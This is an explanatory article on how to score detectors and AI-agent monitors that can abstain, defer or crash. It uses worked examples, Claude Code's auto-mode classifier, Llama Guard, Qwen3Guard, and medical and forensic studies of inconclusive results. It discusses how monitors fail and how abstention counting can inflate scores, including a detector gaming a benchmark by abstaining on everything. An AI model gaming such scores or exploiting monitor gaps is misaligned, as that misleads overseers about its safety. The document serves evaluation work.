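# Scoring classifiers and monitors that can abstain or defer

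## Detectors with three possible answers

A detector is a program that reads a case and reports whether some kind of harm is present in it. The case might be an email, a medical scan, a message to a chatbot, or a shell command that an AI agent is about to run. Engineers tend to call the program a monitor when it watches an AI system at work, and a guardrail when it can also block what it detects. The simplest detectors either flag a case (harm present) or clear it (harm absent). A growing number can also abstain, which means they give no verdict because their confidence is too low or the available evidence does not settle the question.

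Most metrics for comparing detectors assume a verdict on every case. Anyone scoring a detector that abstains must therefore decide how to treat the cases without a verdict, and several choices are defensible. In the example below, this choice changes one detector's detection rate from 70% to 90%.

### Two outputs and a threshold

Most binary detectors first compute a score that should be higher for harmful cases than for benign ones. They then flag every case that scores at or above a threshold and clear the rest. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. A harmful case that the detector clears is a missed detection.

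A detector's operating point is its error rates at the threshold in use. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safety checks for AI agents that use tools, reports these rates for Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". On a curated set of violations, it flagged 85% of the harmful cases and wrongly blocked 9% of the benign ones. On prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read), it flagged 54%, with a false-positive rate of 10%. The operating point depends on the cases as well as the detector, so rates measured on one set need to be checked before they are applied to another.

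Lowering the threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") displays that trade: one moves the threshold through its whole range and plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each stop. The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses it into one number. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give the usual reading of it, as the probability that a positive case has a higher score than a negative one. With ties counting half, and with S standing for the score of a randomly drawn case:

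AUC = P(S_harmful > S_benign) + ½ · P(S_harmful = S_benign)

Suppose a detector gives two harmful cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign cases scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in three of the four harmful–benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors in general but less useful for judging one in service. With a threshold of 0.95, this detector would catch nothing, and its AUC would still be 0.75.

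### The third output

A detector with only two verdicts must give one of them even in doubtful cases. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, provides two examples. In the agent's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews commands before they run. If the agent tries to force-delete a folder whose name is in a variable that nothing in the visible conversation defines, the classifier cannot tell what would be deleted, so it blocks the command until the agent spells out the exact path. If the evidence leaves open whether a code repository is public, the classifier does not block on that ground alone and applies its other rules. Missing evidence therefore leads to a block in the first case and may lead to a clearance in the second, and someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell either case from the confident ones. *Auditable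 Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) argues more generally that a model that must always choose yes or no can hide uncertainty in exactly the cases an operator would rather have reviewed.

The standard formal description comes from Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field. They combine a predictor h, which always has an answer, with a rejector r, which determines whether the answer goes out:

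m(x) = h(x) if the rejector accepts the prediction, and ∅ if it does not

Here x is the case and ∅ means "no verdict". The word "reject" can mislead newcomers. It applies to the prediction, never to the case, so a "rejected" email may still land in the inbox.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to withhold a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because harmful and benign cases look alike in that region. More training data will not necessarily help, since the input may lack the fact that would separate them. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data for the model's answer to be trusted. For a monitor of coding agents, the delete command above would be an ambiguous case, and code in a programming language it had never seen would be a novel one.

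A designer can build a three-answer detector in several ways. A detector with a single harm score can flag cases above an upper threshold, clear those below a lower one, and abstain in between. The designer can instead compute a confidence for each prediction and withhold predictions that fall below a cutoff, or use a separate filter to screen out unusual inputs before they reach the predictor. The designer can also train the model to output abstention as its own class, as *Auditable Decision Models* proposes, and still apply thresholds on top. The choice matters later because a detector with a single score keeps a full ranking of its cases, even those it abstains on, while one that emits only three labels does not.

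*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of abstaining to C.-K. Chow, who worked in 1957 on machines that recognise printed characters. His rule withholds a prediction when the probability of the likeliest class falls below a threshold, and in 1970 he published an analysis of the tradeoff between errors and rejections. The subject grew again in the 2010s under the name "selective classification". El-Yaniv and Wiener published a theory of it in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. In 2018, Madras and colleagues took up "learning to defer", in which training takes account of whoever receives the withheld cases. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*. They estimate from a model's internal activations how likely its answer is to be wrong,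 so that a doubtful answer can go to a person instead. Monitors are also now in routine use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier described above has reviewed agents' commands by default since August 2026 for new sessions on several of the company's plans.

### Deferral, missing outputs and the fallback action

When a detector abstains, the system still has to act on the case. This fallback action can be to let the case through, block it, or send it to review, and the word "abstain" doesn't indicate which.

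Deferral is abstention that passes the case to a named second decision-maker, either a person or another model. A detector can also abstain without deferring. For example, a program that scans last month's logs may mark some entries as undetermined, with nobody assigned to review them.

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built deferral into a guardrail for agents. Before each action, their model outputs Execute, Ask or Refuse, where Ask means putting a question to the user. If Refuse is the most probable of the three, the system refuses. Otherwise, it lets the action run if p_E / (p_E + p_A) reaches a threshold τ, where p_E and p_A are the probabilities of Execute and Ask. Raising τ sends more actions to the user and requires no retraining. The annotators (two language models, with the researchers as referees) labelled 34% of the test steps as Ask, so asking can be the correct answer,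 and the researchers grade the guardrail against three true classes. In a harm detector's test set, by contrast, every case is either harmful or benign, so "abstain" is never the true label.

A crash differs from an abstention because it is a technical failure to obtain a verdict. In Claude Code, a check may time out, a reply may arrive in a form that the program cannot read, or a separate safety filter may refuse to process the classifier's request. Claude Code sometimes reports these failures by saying that auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of an action, which sounds like an abstention. It blocks any action that ends up without a verdict, which is also a reasonable fallback for an abstention, so the two can look identical from outside. An evaluator should log them separately because they need different repairs. Evaluators also should not discard crashes as random noise. If the safety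 filter refuses mostly on alarming material, the missing outputs will be concentrated among the harmful cases, and excluding them will make the detector look better.

Human review works as a fallback only if a reviewer is present and checks the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. In an automated run with no approval prompt, the blocked action does not happen. When Anthropic inserted a clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, they refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial environment, but the gap is wide enough that "sent to review" and "stopped" should also be counted separately.

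### A thousand cases

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are benign.

| True class | Flag | Clear | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 (detections) | 10 (missed detections) | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 27 (false alarms) | 783 (correct clearances) | 90 | 900 |
| All | 97 | 793 | 110 | 1,000 |

The detector decides 97 + 793 = 890 cases, so its coverage, the share of all cases that it decides, is 89%. It makes 37 errors (10 missed detections and 27 false alarms). Traub and colleagues distinguish two error rates. Selective risk divides the errors by the number of decided cases, which gives 37/890, or about 4.2%. Generalized risk divides them by the number of all cases, including the withheld ones, which gives 3.7%.

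The detector abstains on 20% of the harmful cases and 10% of the benign ones. As a result, 18% of the abstained cases (20 of 110) are harmful, compared with 10% of all cases and a little over 1% of the cleared cases. An abstention from this detector is therefore weak evidence of harm.

The detector flagged 70 of the 100 harmful cases and left 20 undecided, so its detection rate depends on how those 20 are counted.

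| Treatment of abstentions | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As if cleared (a miss, when the case is harmful) | 70/100 = 70% | 27/900 = 3% |
| Dropped from the count | 70/80 = 87.5% | 27/810 = 3.3% |
| As if flagged (a detection, when the case is harmful) | 90/100 = 90% | 117/900 = 13% |

All three rows describe the same outputs on the same cases. A binary detector that flags 80 of the 100 harmful cases would have a higher detection rate than this detector in the first row and a lower one in the other two. The false-positive rate also changes from row to row, so each detection rate has to be reported with the false-positive rate from the same row. A claim of 90% detection at 3% false alarms combines the detection rate from the bottom row with the false-positive rate from the top row, and it is true of the whole system only if a reviewer judges every abstained case correctly.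 The right row depends on what happens to the 110 abstained cases, which the table does not show.

The effect also occurs in real detectors. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Alibaba group behind the Qwen models, describes a guardrail with three outputs: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" is not quite an abstention, because it is defined as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which different applications' policies disagree. However, the team labeled such cases for training by running a deliberately strict model and a deliberately lenient one over the data and marking the cases where they conflicted, so the label does identify cases near the boundary. For scoring, "controversial" has to be converted to one of the other two outputs. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

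The team reports F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. For the largest model, F1 on the prompts of the ToxicChat benchmark is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on the Aegis benchmark it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The reported average over seven English prompt benchmarks is 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best rival in the comparison. But that average uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. With a single mode throughout, the published scores average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below PolyGuard. The team discloses this practice in a caption and argues that the line between safe and unsafe differs across benchmarks and that a customer could set the mode to suit a known policy. However, a customer would have to choose the mode before seeing the test results.

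## When an abstention counts as a missed detection

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes are two ways to turn a third output into a verdict. Three others are in common use. Most experience with them comes from medicine, where a scan or blood test may come back neither positive nor negative.

Whether an abstention is a missed detection depends first on whether the score is for the detector alone or for the whole system. A detector misses a harmful case by clearing it, so its abstentions are neither detections nor misses. The whole system misses a harmful case if nobody stops it, so an abstention on a harmful case is a missed detection if the case goes through anyway.

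### Five treatments of the same cases

In the running example, the detector abstained on 20 of the 100 harmful cases and 90 of the 900 benign ones. The first three rows below show the detection and false-positive rates given earlier, along with the overall error rate.

| Treatment of abstentions | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Error rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 87.5% | 3.3% | 37/890 = 4.2% | How reliable is a verdict, when there is one? |
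| Count as clears | 70% | 3% | 57/1,000 = 5.7% | What happens if undecided cases go through? |
| Count as flags | 90% | 13% | 127/1,000 = 12.7% | What happens if the system blocks undecided cases? |
| Count each as an error | 70% | 13% | 147/1,000 = 14.7% | How often does the detector fail to give the right verdict? |
| Report all six cells, with bounds | 70–90% | 3–13% | 3.7–14.7% | What could any fallback action make of these outputs? |

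Excluding abstentions from the score helps someone who has a verdict and wants to know how far to trust it. It is a poor way to compare detectors, because abstaining more often can raise the score. A detector that flagged one obvious attack, cleared one obviously harmless message and abstained on the other 998 cases would have a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms.

Counting all abstentions as clears or all as flags describes a system that either lets every undecided case through or blocks every one. A system could also block a random fraction q of them. Its expected detection rate would then be 70 + 20q percent and its expected false-positive rate 3 + 10q percent, so increasing q would reduce missed detections and add false positives along a straight line between the two rows.

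No sensible fallback would turn every abstention into an error. The system would have to let through all 20 harmful cases on which the detector abstained and block all 90 benign ones, which would require having the right answer for each case and doing the opposite. Counting every abstention as an error is still a fair way to measure how often someone who asked the detector for a verdict got the right one. It also gives the worst result that the outputs allow.

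The last row keeps all the information. Biswas, in *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, writes out the bounds. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the numbers of harmful cases that the detector flags, abstains on and clears. Then:

a₁ / (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) ≤ a₁ / (a₁ + a₃) ≤ (a₁ + a₂) / (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

The left side is the worst case (70% in the example), the middle is the rate after dropping the abstentions (87.5%), and the right side is the best case (90%). The middle rate is close to the best case because dropping the 20 harmful cases on which the detector abstained gives the same rate as assuming it would have flagged 17.5 of them. Nothing in the data supports that assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it if the detector abstains on hard cases.

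Generalized risk, introduced earlier and 3.7% here, is the lower bound on the overall error rate. Reporting it alone in effect counts all 110 abstentions as right answers.

Bounds also show when a comparison doesn't depend on how abstentions are counted. A binary detector with a 92% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate beats the example detector however you count the 110 undecided cases, and one with rates of 65% and 14% loses to it. A detector with rates of 80% and 5% falls inside the bounds, so you can't rank the two without knowing what happens to the undecided cases.

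### Inconclusive results in medicine

Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) proposed the six-cell table for medical tests in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*. Investigators at the time tended to exclude patients whose result was neither positive nor negative, or to put them in a cell of the usual four-cell table where they did not belong. Simel and colleagues proposed adding a row for these patients and reporting the test's yield, which is another name for coverage.

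Biswas adds that the yield should be calculated separately for each true class. The example detector decides 80% of the harmful cases and 90% of the benign ones. Multiplying the detection rate among decided cases by the harmful yield gives the worst-case rate: 87.5% × 80% = 70%. Readers can therefore calculate the worst-case rate if a report gives the detection rate among decided cases and the harmful yield, but using the overall coverage of 89% instead would give the wrong answer.

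The layout that Biswas recommends looks like this for the running example:

| Output | Harmful | Benign | Share of all cases | Share that is harmful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 70 | 27 | 9.7% | 72.2% | 23.3 |
| Abstain | 20 | 90 | 11.0% | 18.2% | 2.0 |
| Clear | 10 | 783 | 79.3% | 1.3% | 0.11 |

An output's likelihood ratio is its frequency among harmful cases divided by its frequency among benign ones. The example detector abstains on 20% of harmful cases and 10% of benign ones, so an abstention has a ratio of 2 and doubles the odds of harm. Simel calls a result "intermediate" if it shifts the odds somewhat and "indeterminate" if its ratio is about 1, which barely changes them. The detector's abstentions are intermediate, so dropping them discards information.

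Most researchers who evaluate medical tests have not followed the advice. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, collected 22 systematic reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies explicitly reported inconclusive or missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the reporting guideline differently.

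They illustrate the cost with a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. The scan was inconclusive for 111 patients, about 15% of the total. (Medical papers call the detection rate "sensitivity", and "specificity" is 100% minus the false-positive rate.)

- Leaving the inconclusive patients out gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, and 99% of the positive results are really cancer.
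- Counting them as positive gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%, and only 58% of the positive results are really cancer.

Sensitivity hardly changes because nearly all the patients with inconclusive scans turned out not to have cancer. The original researchers were considering the scan as a replacement for flexible cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a camera. Shinkins and colleagues prefer the second set of figures because a patient with an inconclusive scan would still have needed a cystoscopy. They recommend grouping inconclusive results in general according to how doctors would treat the patients.

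They make an exception for invalid results, such as those from a contaminated sample or a scanner fault, which resemble crashes in a software detector. The urography researchers had five technical failures among 747 results. They excluded these from the accuracy figures only after checking that the failures were unrelated to who had cancer, and they still reported the number of failures and their causes.

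#### The intention-to-diagnose rule

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, argued for a harsher rule. They studied coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed arteries in the heart. Some scans are unreadable, often because calcium deposits obscure the vessel. The three researchers examined 120 prospective studies that had compared the scan with conventional angiography in every patient. Only 26, with 2,298 patients in all, gave enough detail to fill in both a four-cell and a six-cell table.

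They then pooled the 26 studies twice, once without the unreadable scans and once with each unreadable scan counted as an error. Their conference abstract of the same year reports that counting these scans as errors lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the AUC from 0.99 to 0.93. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from 9.1 to 4.4, so a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by about half as much as the usual analysis suggested. The ratio for a negative scan rose from 0.02 to 0.09, which matters because the test is mainly used to rule disease out.

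Under intention to diagnose, an unreadable scan counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient does not. The 2012 abstract assigns the two labels "according to the reference standard results", and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) states the same rule explicitly. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) reverses the labels, counting diseased patients as false positives and healthy patients as false negatives. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) makes the same mistake in one sentence but gives the correct rule a few sentences later. The reversed version cannot be right, because a false positive is by definition a positive result in someone who doesn't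 have the disease.

Ma and colleagues also have a serious objection to the intention-to-diagnose rule itself. They treat an unreadable scan as missing data and ask what the test would have shown. The chance of an unreadable scan may differ between ill and healthy patients. If it doesn't depend on what the result would have been within each group, the readable scans are a fair sample of that group, and dropping the unreadable ones gives an unbiased sensitivity and specificity. In their simulations of a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, with 10% of results missing, dropping the missing results recovered both figures almost exactly, while intention to diagnose understated each by about 12%.

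They refitted the same 26 heart studies under each treatment:

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count each as an error | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues regard the top row as close to the truth and the bottom row as too pessimistic. I think the disagreement has two separate causes, only one of which is statistical.

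The statistical assumption is that results go missing at random, as they do when a scanner happens to break down. It fits a calcified artery less well, since a radiologist forced to read such a scan would presumably make more mistakes than on a clear one. It fits worst when a detector abstains because its confidence is low, since it then withholds the verdicts it would most often get wrong.

The other part concerns what one wants to know. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the scan would be if every scan were readable. Schuetz and colleagues estimate how often the scan gives the right answer for the patients who are sent for it. Both are reasonable measures, but a patient whose scan is unreadable gets no benefit from the accuracy that Ma and colleagues estimate, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the scanner will have such patients. The estimate by Schuetz and colleagues is the better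 guide to how much work a test or a detector will save.

EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, part of the STARD guideline for reporting diagnostic studies, doesn't require either approach. It lists intention to diagnose as the "worst-case scenario", alongside a best case and a separate category, and asks researchers to report how often indeterminate results occurred and why. For some tests, up to 40% of results can be indeterminate, so the choice of approach often matters a great deal.

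### One study under every treatment

*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2026) reports all six counts for two methods, so readers can check whether how abstentions are scored changes which method scores better. The study compared several ways to classify 300 masses near the ovaries as benign or malignant. All the patients later had surgery, and the laboratory found that 155 masses were malignant and 145 were benign.

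One method, the Simple Rules, is a checklist of ultrasound features that does not apply to every mass. It gave no answer for 51 malignant and 23 benign masses. Another, ChatGPT running GPT-5, received an expert's written description of each mass and gave no clear answer for 14 malignant and 13 benign masses. The table recalculates the results for both from the published counts. For ChatGPT, it uses the version of the prompt that contained only the shape, size and blood flow of the mass.

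| Treatment of missing answers | Simple Rules: detection | False positives | Error rate | GPT-5: detection | False positives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 79.8% | 4.1% | 11.5% | 79.4% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Count as benign | 53.5% | 3.4% | 25.7% | 72.3% | 16.6% | 22.3% |
| Count as malignant | 86.5% | 19.3% | 16.3% | 81.3% | 25.5% | 22.0% |
| Count each as an error | 53.5% | 19.3% | 33.3% | 72.3% | 25.5% | 26.7% |
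| Best case | 86.5% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 81.3% | 16.6% | 17.7% |

The Simple Rules have the lower error rate in three rows, and GPT-5 has it in the other two. Soccio and colleagues used intention to diagnose for their main analysis, which gave the Simple Rules the lowest accuracy of all the methods they tested. But if a clinic treats every mass without an answer as suspicious, the Simple Rules find more of the cancers than GPT-5 and raise fewer false alarms. The ranking reverses because the abstentions are counted differently. With 300 patients, some of these gaps could be due to chance, and the overall error rates would change in a population with fewer cancers.

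Intention to diagnose also changes what a positive result means. Under that rule, the study reports that 74.8% of the Simple Rules' positives were malignant (83 of 111), but 23 of those 111 were benign masses for which the Simple Rules gave no answer. When the Simple Rules did classify a mass as malignant, they were right 94.3% of the time (83 of 88), which is the figure a doctor looking at a positive result needs. Intention to diagnose is therefore usable for detection and false-positive rates but misleading about how reliable a flag is.

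### The dispute over inconclusive firearm comparisons

Forensic scientists have been arguing over the same question. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two bullets or cartridge cases and usually reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an exclusion (different guns fired them), or an inconclusive result. Researchers estimate examiners' error rates with test pairs whose origin they know, and a judge may have to consider those rates before admitting the evidence in court. *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, by Swofford, Lund and colleagues, describes a continuing controversy over how inconclusive decisions should affect judgments of reliability.

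The argument for counting "inconclusive" answers as errors is that every test pair came from either one gun or two, the examiner's task was to determine which, and "inconclusive" does not do that. If the running example were a firearms study, counting them this way would give an error rate of 14.7%. The premise about the task is the weak one, because a bullet may be so deformed that no examiner could tell. Penalising examiners for saying so gives them a reason to guess.

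It seems right that an "inconclusive" answer can't be an error, because an error is a false statement about the origin of the bullets and "inconclusive" makes no statement about their origin. But the argument for counting inconclusive answers as correct goes wrong by treating everything that isn't an error as a success. This is what happens when inconclusive answers stay in the denominator of the error rate and never enter the numerator. The error rate in the example drops to 3.7%, and an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every pair would have an error rate of zero.

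Researchers can also treat an inconclusive answer as neither right nor wrong and count it in a separate column. This is logically the tidiest position, but the published result has to include that column. If they remove the inconclusive answers and report only the 4.2% error rate, an examiner who avoids every difficult pair still looks better than one who attempts them.

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, reject the other three positions' shared assumption that all inconclusive answers deserve the same treatment. They argue that "inconclusive" is the right answer, and an identification is an error, when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, but that "inconclusive" is itself an error when the marks are good enough to support one. In a reply, Biedermann and Kotsoglou identify these "erroneous inconclusive" decisions as the main source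 of the distortion that Dror and Scurich see in published error rates.

In their view, the error rate in the running example is (37 + k + j) / 1,000, where k is the number of abstentions on cases that the evidence did settle, and j is the number of verdicts that matched the truth although the evidence did not support them. If j is zero, the rate is between 3.7% and 14.7%. The lucky guesses counted in j can push it higher, and none of the five treatments would show that increase.

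k and j are hard to find because knowing which gun fired a bullet doesn't establish whether the marks were good enough to show it. Weller and Morris (2020), in a commentary on Dror and Scurich's article, say it proposes two study designs for deciding when an inconclusive answer is an error, one of which has a panel of expert examiners decide in advance. That makes the profession's own judgment part of the standard its members are tested against. If the panel is too cautious, it will excuse the same excessive caution in the examiners being tested. The same problem arises when labeling whether abstention was warranted in other kinds of cases.

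Much of the rest of the dispute would matter less if every study published its six counts, because anyone could then calculate the error rate they preferred. Unlike a single inconclusive rate, the counts would also show how many inconclusive answers were for bullets from the same gun and how many were for bullets from different guns. This matters for fairness, because an inconclusive answer may deprive an innocent suspect of a helpful exclusion when the guns were different, or deprive the prosecution of an identification when the gun was the same.

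### Whether the fallback action settles the matter

For someone running a detector, whether an abstention counts as a missed detection seems to depend only on the fallback action. The 20 harmful cases on which the detector abstained all get past if the system lets them through, and none do if it blocks them. The detector also cleared 10 harmful cases, so 30 get past in the first system and 10 in the second. The second system also blocks 90 more benign cases, or 4.5 for every additional harmful case it stops.

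This is essentially the rule that Shinkins and colleagues give for medical tests, and it works when the system handles every abstention the same way. An abstention on a harmful case is a missed detection if the system always lets the case through when it abstains, but not if it always blocks it.

Counting abstentions as positive or negative works less well when the fallback is another decision. Biswas describes a heart test, the instantaneous wave-free ratio, that doctors can use with two thresholds. They treat the narrowed artery if the ratio is 0.85 or below, leave it alone if the ratio is 0.94 or above, and in between take a second measurement that requires a drug. The middle group is therefore neither positive nor negative until the second measurement is taken. That measurement is also the reference standard for the first. In a study that uses it as the standard, every withheld case will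 come out right, so abstentions lead to extra measurements instead of errors, and the best-case bound is the correct accuracy for the combined procedure.

The fallback is rarely as accurate as the labels used to score the detector. When withheld cases go to a person, the number of misses also depends on that person's errors. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of harmful cases, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command described earlier, they would stop about 3 of the 20 and let 17 through, so most of those abstentions would end as missed detections.

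The fallback in operation may also differ from the one in the manual. A review queue may automatically release any case that nobody has looked at within an hour, so an abstention on a busy night only delays the release. A program that scans last month's logs cannot block the actions it flags, whatever its settings, because they have already happened. An evaluator should follow a sample of abstentions to the end and record what happened in each case.

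A more basic objection to using the fallback is that it scores the whole system rather than the detector. Suppose two companies buy the same detector. One blocks the undecided cases and reports a detection rate of 90%, while the other lets them through and reports 70%. A number that depends so heavily on a customer's settings would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a new version is better, or a buyer comparing two products. At the extreme, if a detector abstained on every case and the system blocked all abstentions, the system would stop 100% of the harm even though the detector had identified none of it.

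The objection is correct, and the reply is to report both levels. At the level of the detector, that means three rates for each true class, with no conversion:

- Of the harmful cases, the example detector flags 70%, clears 10% and abstains on 20%.
- Of the benign cases, it flags 3%, clears 87% and abstains on 10%.

System-level results include the share of harmful cases that the detector or its fallback stopped, the share of benign cases that were blocked, and the name of the fallback. If a detector abstains on every case and the fallback blocks them all, the system's detection rate and false-positive rate are both 100%, while the detector-level rates show that the detector never decided a case.

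From the detector-level rates, anyone can calculate the system-level result of blocking all the undecided cases or letting them all through, but the system-level rates aren't enough to recover the detector-level ones. A system that stops 90% of the harm and blocks 13% of the benign cases might contain the example detector, or it might contain a binary detector that flags all of those cases outright. The binary detector gives a reviewer 207 undifferentiated flags, while the example detector separates 97 cases flagged as harmful from 110 abstentions. Having a competent reviewer check the abstentions could remove many of the false alarms, but the system-level figures don't show this.

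Detector-level rates need a qualification, because designers choose when a detector should abstain with a particular fallback in mind. A detector built to hand doubtful cases to a specialist will abstain more freely than one whose abstentions pass through without review. Testing the first detector without a specialist, and counting every abstention as a miss, measures it in a use it wasn't designed for. The result is still useful to a customer who has no specialist. For a general comparison, the developer should state the intended fallback next to the six counts so that customers with a different fallback can recalculate.

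## Putting a price on errors and abstentions

The six counts record what a detector did, but not how much each outcome matters. A missed attack may do far more damage than a wrongly blocked message, and a reviewer's time costs money. If an operator can put a price on each outcome, multiplying each count by its price and adding the results gives a single total cost. The same prices determine when the detector should withhold a decision.

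### The cheapest of three answers

Let m be the cost of a miss, f the cost of a false alarm and a the cost of an abstention. Correct verdicts cost nothing. The unit can be money, minutes or anything else, provided it is the same for all three. Assume also that someone resolves every withheld case correctly, so that a is all an abstention costs. (If reviewers make mistakes, the expected cost of those mistakes belongs in a as well.)

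For a case that has probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are:

- Clear: p · m, because clearing is wrong only if the case is harmful.
- Flag: (1 − p) · f, because flagging is wrong only if the case is benign.
- Abstain: a, whatever the case turns out to be.

Clearing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p · m < a, or p < a/m. Flagging has a lower expected loss than abstaining when (1 − p) · f < a, or p > 1 − a/f. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore to clear when p is below a/m, flag when it is above 1 − a/f, and abstain in between.

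There is only something in between if a/m is smaller than 1 − a/f. Dividing both sides by a and rearranging gives the condition

a < mf / (m + f)

This limit is the expected cost of flagging or clearing the most doubtful case. The two verdicts have the same expected cost, mf/(m + f), when p = f/(m + f). At any other p, the better verdict has a lower expected cost. An abstention that costs more than mf/(m + f) is therefore always worse than choosing the better verdict.

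Friedel's *On Abstaining Classifiers* (2005) proves the same limit without assuming that the detector's probabilities are right. The proof compares abstaining on a batch of cases with flagging them all or clearing them all. When a is above the limit, one of these two options always has a lower cost than abstaining, whatever the mix of cases. Friedel also covers correct verdicts that have a cost, such as the time an investigator spends on a genuine alarm. Subtracting that cost from the other costs for the same true class doesn't change the ranking of the possible thresholds.

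### The running example with prices

Suppose the penalty is 100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for an abstention. The detector should then clear cases with a probability below 0.02, flag those above 0.8 and abstain on the rest. Abstaining can lower the expected penalty here because the penalty for an abstention is below the limit of 1,000/110, or about 9.1.

| What happens to the 110 abstentions | Misses | False alarms | Abstentions | Total cost |
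|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone resolves them correctly | 10 × 100 | 27 × 10 | 110 × 2 | 1,490 |
| The system flags them | 10 × 100 | 117 × 10 | 0 | 2,170 |
| The system clears them | 30 × 100 | 27 × 10 | 0 | 3,270 |

Abstaining saves 680 compared with flagging the same cases. The saving would shrink as reviews became more expensive and disappear if each abstention cost about 8.2.

However, the detector's thresholds are not optimal at these prices. Only 72% of its flags are harmful, below the 80% required to justify flagging. The 27 false alarms cost 270, while sending all 97 flagged cases to a reviewer would cost 194 and reduce the total to 1,414. Flagging those 97 cases makes sense only if an abstention costs more than about 2.8, and abstaining on the other 110 makes sense only if it costs less than 8.2. An operator who is content with the current settings is implicitly pricing an abstention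 between those two figures.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, the classic result about rejection, covers the case in which both errors cost the same. With m and f set to 1 and the price of an abstention set to c, the detector clears below c, flags above 1 − c, and abstains in between. The limit on c becomes one half. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri explain in *Learning with Rejection* that a random guess between two classes costs one half on average, so guessing is better than abstaining at a higher price. They also exclude a price of zero, because the best policy would then be to abstain on everything.

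In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the general rule, which they credit to Chow's 1970 paper. For any set of losses, the classifier finds the verdict with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss is higher than the loss for rejecting. The three-way rule above applies this to two classes with unequal losses.

Two of the error rates discussed earlier correspond to extreme values of c. Generalized risk sets c to 0. Intention to diagnose counts every abstention as an error, which sets c to 1. That is twice the limit, so a detector tuned to minimize this rate would never abstain. Intention to diagnose is therefore a bad target for deciding when a test should abstain, though it may still be a useful measure.

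A detector that abstains whenever its confidence is below a single cutoff, say 80%, follows the symmetric rule even if its errors have very different costs. If a case has a 10% chance of being harmful, the detector is 90% confident that it is benign and clears it. At the prices in the example, clearing the case has an expected cost of 10, while abstaining would have cost 2.

### When abstaining on everything wins

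If the penalty for an abstention falls from 2 to 1, the example detector's total penalty is 1,000 + 270 + 110 = 1,380. A program that abstains on all 1,000 cases without reading any of them scores better, with a total penalty of 1,000.

If an abstention penalty of 1 is the full cost of having someone resolve a case correctly, the score is right to rank a program that abstains on every case above the detector, and the operator should switch the detector off and send everything to the reviewers. But if a benchmark designer picked the penalty by convention, abstaining on every case becomes a way to game the score and outrank a detector that gave hundreds of correct verdicts.

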